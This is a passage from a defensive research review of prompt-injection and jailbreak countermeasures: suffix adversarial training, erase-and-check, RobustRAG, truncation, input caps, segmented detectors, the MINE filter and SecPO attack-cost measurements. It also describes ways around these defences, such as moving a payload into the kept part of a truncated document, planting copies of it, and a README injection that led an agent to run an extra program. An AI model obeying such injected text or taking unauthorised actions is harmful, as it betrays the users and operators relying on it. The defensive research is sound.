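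Fu and colleagues tested the idea on five open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, training with suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacking with suffixes of 5 to 120. Training on 20 tokens reduced the success rate of attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. When the same search method produced the training and test attacks, the attack success rate correlated with √M_test / M_train at above 0.7 on all five models. These results are good evidence that training on short suffixes helps against longer ones, but weaker evidence for the square root, because the simple ratio M_test / M_train would probably correlate with success too.

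The relationship was less consistent for the four search methods not used in training, partly because training cut the success of two of them to nearly zero in most cases, leaving little variation to explain. Two attacks that use readable language instead of a suffix responded differently to training. On Vicuna, DeepInception succeeded 76% of the time before training, 39% after training with 5-token suffixes, 15% with 10-token suffixes and never with 20 tokens or more. The other attack, in which another model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 84% of the time before training and 53% after training with 5-token suffixes. Longer training suffixes made little further difference, with success rates between 42% and 55%. Many injections are also readable instructions without an optimised suffix, so the square-root rule may have little bearing on them. The rule didn't describe many-shot attacks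 either. When Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten shots, the attack still grew stronger as they increased the number towards 30.

### Certifying a filter by erasing tokens

Adversarial training may make a model more robust, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular attack will fail. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) offers a guarantee for a safety filter, a program that labels prompts as harmful or safe. Its method, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the prompt and on versions of it with up to d tokens removed, and rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful.

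To prove this, suppose an attacker disguises a harmful request by adding at most d tokens. One of the shortened versions that erase-and-check tests is the original request. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, erase-and-check must reject the disguised prompt, whatever the added tokens are and however the attacker found them.

The cost depends on where the added tokens can be. The table gives the number of checks for a received prompt of n tokens.

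| Position of the added tokens | Number of checks | n = 100, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d + 1 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1 + Σ (n − j + 1), for j from 1 to d | 1,811 |
| Scattered | Σ C(n, j), for j from 0 to d | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j tokens out of n. At a billion checks per second, the scattered case would take more than 20,000 years. Two separate blocks of up to 20 tokens each would require over a million checks. Longer documents also require more computation. One block of up to 20 tokens in a 5,000-token document requires 99,811 checks, each on nearly the whole document.

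Kumar and colleagues tested two filters. Llama 2 detected 92% of 520 harmful requests, and DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier that they trained for the task, detected all 120 in its test set. These are also the certified detection rates for any d, because the proof only requires the filter to detect the request without the adversarial tokens. A larger d makes the method slower and can cause more false alarms. Accuracy on safe prompts matters just as much as the certified rate, because a filter that rejected everything would have a certified rate of 100%. When set to protect against up to d = 20 tokens added at the end, the method accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

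Those prompts averaged only about 14 tokens, yet checking for six scattered tokens took DistilBERT 28 seconds per prompt. On long documents, false alarms could become a serious problem. If each check had an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, 1,811 checks would reject 17% of safe prompts, and 99,811 would reject nearly all of them. Most of the shortened versions are almost identical, so real checks are not independent and the true rates would probably be lower.

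#### Applying the certificate to injections

Erase-and-check suits jailbreaks better than prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the filter can recognise the harmful request that remains after the method removes the disguise. In an injection, the added text may be the only harmful part, so removing it leaves a harmless document. The guarantee can still apply if the filter flags a document containing a plainly worded injection. Erase-and-check would then catch the same injection with up to d tokens of optimised text added.

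But the attacker could reword the instruction instead of adding to it. The proof doesn't cover that, because erasing text wouldn't recover the plain wording. A filter would therefore have to directly recognise a persuasive paragraph from a supposed authority, which worked well in the document experiments.

### Limiting the number of corrupted passages

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) assumes a limit on the number of malicious passages instead of the number of adversarial tokens. Its defence, RobustRAG, is for systems that search for relevant passages and give them to a language model to answer a question. Normally the model reads all the passages together, so one malicious passage can affect how it uses the others. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers.

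To illustrate the guarantee, suppose a system answers a multiple-choice question using ten passages. If the attacker inserts one passage at the top of the search results, it pushes out the tenth, and nine honest passages remain. If five of them support answer A, three support B and one supports C, the malicious passage can raise B to four votes at most, so A still wins. In general, the leading answer is safe if its lead among the remaining honest passages is greater than the number of malicious ones. The length of a malicious passage doesn't affect this guarantee, because each passage counts as one vote whether it has 20 tokens or 10,000.

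Free-form answers are harder to count, since "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" should support the same answer. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and has the model write a final response from the common ones. Another has the model read each passage separately and adds up the resulting probabilities for each possible next token. Because a probability can't exceed 1, each passage can add at most 1 to a token's total, which again limits its influence.

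Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions about recent news with Mistral-7B and ten passages per question. Without an attack, the keyword version of RobustRAG answered 71% correctly, and an ordinary system answered 69%. For 38% of the questions, they could certify that the answer would remain correct whatever one malicious passage contained. On multiple-choice questions, the figure was 71%. Certified accuracy fell as the number of malicious passages rose, reaching zero at five of the ten. When they ran actual attacks with one malicious passage, prompt injection succeeded in 66% to 100% of cases on ordinary systems and in at most 15% with RobustRAG.

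Calculating the certificate requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be benign. A deployed system has neither, so the 38% is an estimate for similar questions, and a user can't determine from it whether a particular answer is safe. Reading passages separately also makes it harder to answer questions that require facts from several of them, and Xiang and colleagues left such questions for future work.

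One attacker may also supply several malicious passages. If a system splits a long web page into passages and retrieves five of them, that attacker could control half of the votes. The guarantee covers only the final answer, so an agent that can use tools while reading a single passage might send an email before the vote.

### When a limit on length is enough

A limit on adversarial text helps these two defences because each is designed to use it. In erase-and-check, the limit d keeps the number of possible insertions small enough to check them all, at least when the added tokens form one block. In RobustRAG, the limit is on the number of votes that adversarial text can affect, regardless of its length. Input caps in deployed applications usually restrict only the total amount of text, all of which could be adversarial.

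A cap could provide a guarantee by itself if it were low enough for a developer to test every possible input. Suppose a form field accepts one token from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the model always chooses its most likely output. The developer could run the model on all 50,000 inputs and confirm that none causes a forbidden action. Two tokens would require 2.5 billion runs, and 20 tokens would require about 10⁹⁴. Even the one-token guarantee would hold only for the exact model and surrounding text the developer tested, so a different user request would require another 50,000 runs.

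For longer inputs, a developer would need a proof that every successful attack is longer than the cap. Bhargava and colleagues' theorem has that form, but it covers only one attention layer. For a complete model, a cap of a few hundred tokens may block particular attacks, but none of these theorems rules out a shorter attack that works.

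## Tests of truncation, input caps and filtering as defences

No theorem gives a safe length for untrusted text, but developers can still limit it. Limits are easy to add, they work with any model, and some vendors recommend them. Whether they stop prompt injection depends on how much text the attack needs and whether the attacker can adapt to the limit.

### What current guidance recommends

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* guide for developers recommends limiting how much text a user can enter because this "helps avoid prompt injection". It suggests no particular limit and cites no measurements. The advice concerns what users type, so it doesn't directly cover instructions someone else has planted in a document or web page.

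OpenAI also suggests replacing free text with a menu of approved options, such as a list of films. A menu restricts the content of the input as well as its length. A developer can test every option on a menu of 1,000 films.

Salesforce's *Validate User-Controlled Data Added to a Prompt* recommends length limits for the narrower purpose of weakening "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell a model to play an AI without rules, and virtualization attacks, which place a request inside an imagined scenario. These are mainly jailbreak techniques, and they often need a long set-up, unlike a one-sentence injection.

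OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranked prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Another OWASP category, "unbounded consumption", covers attacks that overload an application or run up its bill. Security vendor FireTail's guide to that category, *LLM10 Unbounded Consumption* (2025), recommends limiting input size and requests per user. An application may therefore need an input cap even if the cap does nothing to stop injection.

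In 2024, Anil and colleagues at Anthropic called a shorter context window the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaks entirely, but they wanted a solution that let users keep the benefits of long inputs. The window would also have to be very short, because even the windows of about 4,000 tokens common in early 2023 had room for some demonstrations.

OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* recommends limiting the damage that a successful attack on an agent can do. It compares an agent to a customer support worker who can give out gift cards and deals with people who may try to mislead them. The employer should limit what the worker can do, for example by setting a maximum gift card value, which would apply however long the misleading message was.

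### Truncation

Suppose an application keeps the first K tokens of an N-token document, and a payload of ℓ tokens is equally likely to start at any place where it fits. The chance that the whole payload survives is

(K − ℓ + 1) / (N − ℓ + 1)

If the application keeps 4,000 of 10,000 tokens, a 100-token payload survives 39.4% of the time and a very short one about 40%. If surviving payloads succeed half the time, truncation cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 50% to 20%.

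That reduction depends on random placement. An attacker who knows the rule can put the payload in the first 4,000 tokens, which are always kept. An attacker who can use the application can easily discover the rule by uploading a long document and asking about something on its last page. Moving the payload to the top may make it less effective against some models, but this effect varies too much to be a dependable defence.

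Keeping the rule secret or making it random doesn't solve the problem. If the application keeps a randomly chosen block of 4,000 consecutive tokens, a 100-token payload in the middle of the document survives about 65% of the time, because more of the possible blocks include the middle than either end. With two suitably spaced copies, at least one always survives. Legitimate users would also get answers based on a different part of their document each time.

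Truncation could still help indirectly, because some defences work better on short text. Meta-SecAlign 8B, for example, resisted every attack on paper abstracts but failed against most attacks on full papers. Shortening the input might make such a defence effective again, even if the payload remains. But cutting a paper to the length of its abstract would remove most of the content a reviewer needs.

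### Caps on the input, each source and the number of sources

An input cap of L tokens leaves room for at most L/s demonstrations of s tokens each. A 4,000-token cap fits 20 demonstrations of 200 tokens, so it excludes a 256-shot attack with demonstrations of that size, which would need 51,200 tokens. An attacker could still fit a 20-token instruction, which takes up 0.5% of the cap, or repeat it up to 200 times.

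The power law for many-shot attacks gives a rough estimate of the cap's effect. In the earlier example, with C = 10, α = 0.5 and no floor, cutting the number of demonstrations from 256 to 20 lowers the probability of the harmful response from 54% to 11%. An attacker can respond by writing shorter demonstrations. If 50-token demonstrations were just as effective, 80 of them would fit and the probability would be 33%.

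An application that reads several sources can limit the total length, the length of each source, and the number of sources. If T is the total limit, S is the limit per source and the attacker controls m of the sources, the most adversarial text the model can read is

min(T, m × S)

Suppose a system reads up to ten web pages, takes at most 1,000 tokens from each, and stops at 8,000 tokens in total. An attacker who controls one page gets 1,000 tokens, enough for five 200-token demonstrations. An attacker who controls four pages gets 4,000 tokens, enough for 20.

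Each limit covers a gap left by the others. One page could fill all 8,000 tokens if there were no limit per source, and an agent that opened 50 pages could read 50,000 tokens if that were the only limit.

A limit on the number of sources also reduces the chance of encountering an injection. If each page independently has a 1% chance of containing one, an agent has about a 10% chance of encountering at least one if it reads ten pages and about a 39% chance if it reads 50. The limit doesn't provide this protection against an attacker whose page ranks first in the search results. If one person controls several websites, counting each website as a separate source can also understate the attacker's share of the input.

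If an application enforces its total input limit by dropping the oldest text first, a long tool result could push out the user's request or the developer's instructions. The application should reserve space for trusted text and cap only the rest.

#### The cost to legitimate documents

The long passages in LC-Inj-SQuAD, the dataset Phan and colleagues created for their paired tests, range from 4,180 to 5,837 tokens, so a 4,000-token cap would shorten all of them. If the cap kept the first 4,000 tokens, it would rarely cut the sentence with the answer, which is usually near the middle. Keeping only the first 1,500 would cut that sentence from nearly every passage but still leave room for an injected instruction of ordinary length.

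Truncation would remove more from academic papers. Liu and colleagues note that a submission can exceed 10,000 tokens. A 4,000-token cap would remove more than 60% of a paper that long, and a reviewer working from the first 4,000 tokens might never reach the results.

The application could instead split a 10,000-token paper across three calls, each within the cap. This would keep all of the legitimate text but also the payload, which would make up a larger share of the call that contained it. The injection might then affect only one of the three outputs, unless a later step combined them and carried the attacker's text into the final answer.

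### Splitting the text for a detector

A detector can also read a document in pieces, even if the model later reads it whole. A 170-token injection makes up 1.7% of a 10,000-token paper but 34% of a 500-token segment, so it should be easier to spot in the segment.

Liu and colleagues tried this because detectors did badly on whole documents. The table shows the results for three detectors on the synthetic documents. PIShield uses a language model's internal features, and the two versions of Prompt Guard are classifiers from Meta. In each cell, the first figure is the share of clean documents the detector wrongly flagged, and the second is the share of attacked documents it missed.

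| Detector | Papers | Résumés | Emails | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0% / 34% | 0% / 45% | 0% / 85% | 0% / 13% |
| Prompt Guard | 4% / 62% | 0% / 42% | 1% / 98% | 0% / 37% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 75% / 0% | 41% / 0% | 95% / 0% | 73% / 5% |

Prompt Guard 2 missed almost no injections, but its flags would be nearly useless in practice. If one paper in 100 contained an injection, only about one in 75 of the papers it flagged would contain one.

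Liu and colleagues divided each input into equal-length segments, ran the detectors on every segment, and flagged the whole input if any segment looked malicious. Smaller segments reduced missed attacks for most detectors but substantially increased false alarms, and no detector achieved a good balance at any segment size they tested. This includes PIShield, which looks like the best candidate for splitting because it missed many attacks but raised no false alarms on unsplit inputs.

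Each extra segment adds another chance of a false alarm, as with the window-based detector described earlier. If errors were independent, keeping the false alarm rate at 1% for a 10,000-token paper would require a rate of about 0.05% for each 500-token segment.

Some detectors can read only a limited length, and a checker that truncates its input leaves the remaining text unchecked.

### Keeping only the relevant text

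MINE, the filter that Phan and colleagues published in November 2026, selects text by its relevance to the user's question, whereas truncation selects it by position, which an attacker can control. MINE also caps the input, keeping at most 40 pieces of a long passage.

MINE first splits the passage into sentences, joining short ones until each piece has at least 50 characters. A separate model converts the question and each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. MINE then looks for a set of pieces with a high value of

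−½ log(1 − r²) − 0.4 × V

Here r is the similarity between the question and the average of the chosen pieces, and V measures how widely the pieces differ from that average. With natural logarithms, the first term is 0.51 at a similarity of 0.8 but only 0.14 at 0.5. Testing every set would take too long, so MINE gives each piece a weight, adjusts the weights in 20 steps, and keeps the pieces with the highest weights.

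An injected advertisement in a passage about a building usually scores badly on both terms, because it has little to do with the question and differs from the other pieces. MINE also puts the most relevant piece first, so an attacker who places text at the end of a document can't be sure where that text will appear in the prompt.

On the long passages, MINE kept the ASR at or below 3.31% for all five fixed attacks on all three models. The average ASR ranged from 0.4% to 1.6%, compared with 73% to 87% without a defence. Under attack, the models answered 81% to 89% of the questions correctly with MINE and 9% to 31% without it.

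The penalty for variation made a large difference. On short passages, keeping the five pieces most similar to the question left an average ASR of 7.6% on Llama-3.1-70B and 10.6% on Qwen3-30B. MINE also kept five pieces and lowered both rates to about 0.5%. However, some of MINE's overall benefit may come from the instruction it places after the selected text, which tells the model to answer only from that evidence. Trusted text at the end of a prompt can itself weaken an injection.

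#### The adaptive test

Phan and colleagues then tried their adaptive attack on MINE. The attacker knew the algorithm and all its settings, and matched the injected text to the document's topic. The table shows Llama-3.1-70B's results with MINE, with the results for the fixed attacks averaged.

| Passages | Attack | ASR | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Fixed | 0.6% | 91.9% |
| Short | Adaptive | 4.8% | 85.5% |
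| Long | Fixed | 0.4% | 89.3% |
| Long | Adaptive | 23.2% | 65.1% |

With 694 questions, the 95% interval for the 23.2% figure is about 20% to 26%. Accuracy on the long passages fell by 24 points and the ASR rose by 23, so the injection probably caused most of the drop in accuracy.

The cap may explain why the attack worked better on long passages. MINE kept 40 pieces of each long passage but only five of each short one. An injected piece in a long passage therefore only had to rank in the top 40, and many of the other pieces were background text that didn't answer the question. A smaller cap might have excluded more injections, but it might also have lost more answers. Phan and colleagues used the same settings throughout, so their results don't show how the ASR changes with the cap.

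MINE was still much better than no defence, which left an ASR of 98.9% under the adaptive attack. Another defence, a detector trained on labelled attacks, kept the ASR at zero, but the model then answered only 23% of the questions correctly. Phan and colleagues tested the adaptive attack on one model. An attacker who could revise the text after each failure might do better.

#### Where relevance is hard to judge

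A relevance filter needs a specific request, such as "Who designed this building?", which makes most of a passage irrelevant. A request like "review this paper" doesn't, so keeping only 40 sentences could remove a weakness the reviewer should find. MINE's method of splitting text also assumes ordinary prose, and Phan and colleagues warn that it may not isolate an injection in code or tables.

The version of the filter adapted for tool results kept up to 80% of the pieces in their original order. In tests of whether an agent called a harmful tool, the attack success rate fell from 98.8% to 0.1% on Qwen3-30B and from 96.5% to 2.1% on Llama-3.1-70B. The share of Llama's outputs that followed the required format also fell, from 98.8% to 90.2%. These tests used fixed attacks, so they don't show whether the filter would protect an agent from an attacker who adapted to it.

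### How much a defence can raise the cost of an attack

A defence can be worthwhile even if it only makes attacks require more effort. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this added effort for a defence that changes the model and leaves the input at full length. They used an automated search to create strong injections, with 240 attempts per training example, then trained a model to answer each injected input as the original model would have answered the same input without the injection. They trained their main model, Qwen3.6-27B, on injections optimised against a smaller Llama model.

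To test the result, another language model wrote and revised injections for 80 combinations of a user task and an attacker goal, with up to 800 attempts at each. The costs and attempt counts in the table cover only successful attacks.

| Model | ASR within 800 attempts | Mean attempts | Mean cost | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 81.3% | 26 | $0.88 | $0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign | 78.8% | 109 | $5.92 | $2.56 |
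| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO | 8.8% | 227 | $34.90 | $13.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.3% | 164 | $8.64 | $1.44 |

A successful attack cost an average of $34.90 against SecPO and $5.92 against Meta-SecAlign, an older training defence. The undefended model cost $0.88 to attack. The $34.90 figure averages only seven successes, so one expensive search could have changed it considerably.

The averages also leave out the attempts spent on failed searches. If every failed search used all 800 attempts, the attacker needed about 325 attempts per success against Meta-SecAlign and 8,570 against SecPO. That is about 26 times as many, although the table shows only a doubling. The larger figure is more realistic for an attacker who can't tell in advance which searches will succeed.

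Dollar costs also depend on which model writes the attacks. The tests in the table used Gemini 2.5 Pro. With cheaper models, Chen and colleagues can run all 80 searches for less than $200, or under $2.50 per 800-attempt search, even if every search fails. Cheaper models may find fewer successful attacks, but the $34.90 should not be read as a lasting minimum price.

In practice, attackers also need to see whether each attempt worked. OWASP's *2. Input threats* recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns such as a high frequency of requests. This could expose an attacker who makes hundreds of attempts, but not one who practised on a private copy of an open-weight model.

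SecPO training did not noticeably reduce Qwen3.6-27B's usefulness. On ordinary agent tasks in AgentDojo, the model succeeded 89.7% of the time before training and 90.7% after. On AgentDyn, another set of agent tasks, it succeeded 71.7% of the time both before and after. By contrast, an input cap strict enough to hinder short injections would reduce performance on long documents.

#### The missing comparison for caps

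None of these studies tested an adaptive attacker under several length limits. Phan and colleagues kept the size of their selection fixed, and Chen and colleagues varied the model's training. The closest evidence is from the 2023 contest that deducted points for every token. It shows that attackers can shorten their text when given a reason to, but not how often they succeed at each length.

In the attack on document rankings, the shorter strings took 2.3 times as many search iterations as the longer ones. If a cap raised the mean cost of attacking undefended Qwen3.6-27B by the same factor, the cost would go from $0.88 to roughly $2. The factor could be quite different for an agent, but it would have to be about 40 to match the $34.90 measured with SecPO.

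A direct test could run the same search with limits of 50, 200 and 1,000 tokens, and again with no limit. Chen and colleagues' search already sorts candidate injections into bands of 64 characters, so it keeps promising short ones as well as long ones. For each limit, researchers should report the ASR, the cost including failed searches, and how well the agent completes ordinary tasks under that limit. The attacker must be allowed to search again at each limit, because truncating an existing attack would show only that it was written for a longer input.

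### Which attacks a cap affects

An input cap stops attacks that need more text than it allows. A 4,000-token cap excludes prompts with hundreds of 200-token demonstrations and prompts that use more than 100,000 tokens of filler to weaken a model's refusals. It also stops attacks that fill the context window to cut the model's answer short. Applications that only need short inputs can block these attacks with almost no loss of function. The cap should apply to the whole conversation, or an attacker could spread the demonstrations over several messages.

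Other attacks benefit from length but can work without it. With less space, an attacker may have to condense a persuasive paragraph, use fewer demonstrations or search longer for an effective string. A limit per source may force the attacker to obtain several pages instead of one. These obstacles should make attacks harder, but by an unknown amount, and an attacker who finds a good short version can reuse it.

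Spreading text over several sources may not help an attacker who only needs to give a direct instruction. Chen and colleagues also tested 1,838 agent tasks from the DTaP benchmark, 123 of which had injected text in at least two tools. The undefended Qwen model had an ASR of 51.2% on those 123 tasks and 50.8% overall. The tasks differ in other ways, but the results give no sign that injecting text into more tools made the attacks more successful. Limiting the number of sources would therefore offer little protection once the agent had read one malicious source.

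An input cap does little to stop short, plausible instructions. Chen and colleagues examined successful attacks on the SecPO model and found that the injection often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent also completed the user's task. One of these injections, in a project's README file, told the agent that it had to create and run an extra program for the tests to pass. Any cap that lets an agent read an ordinary README would let it read that instruction too.
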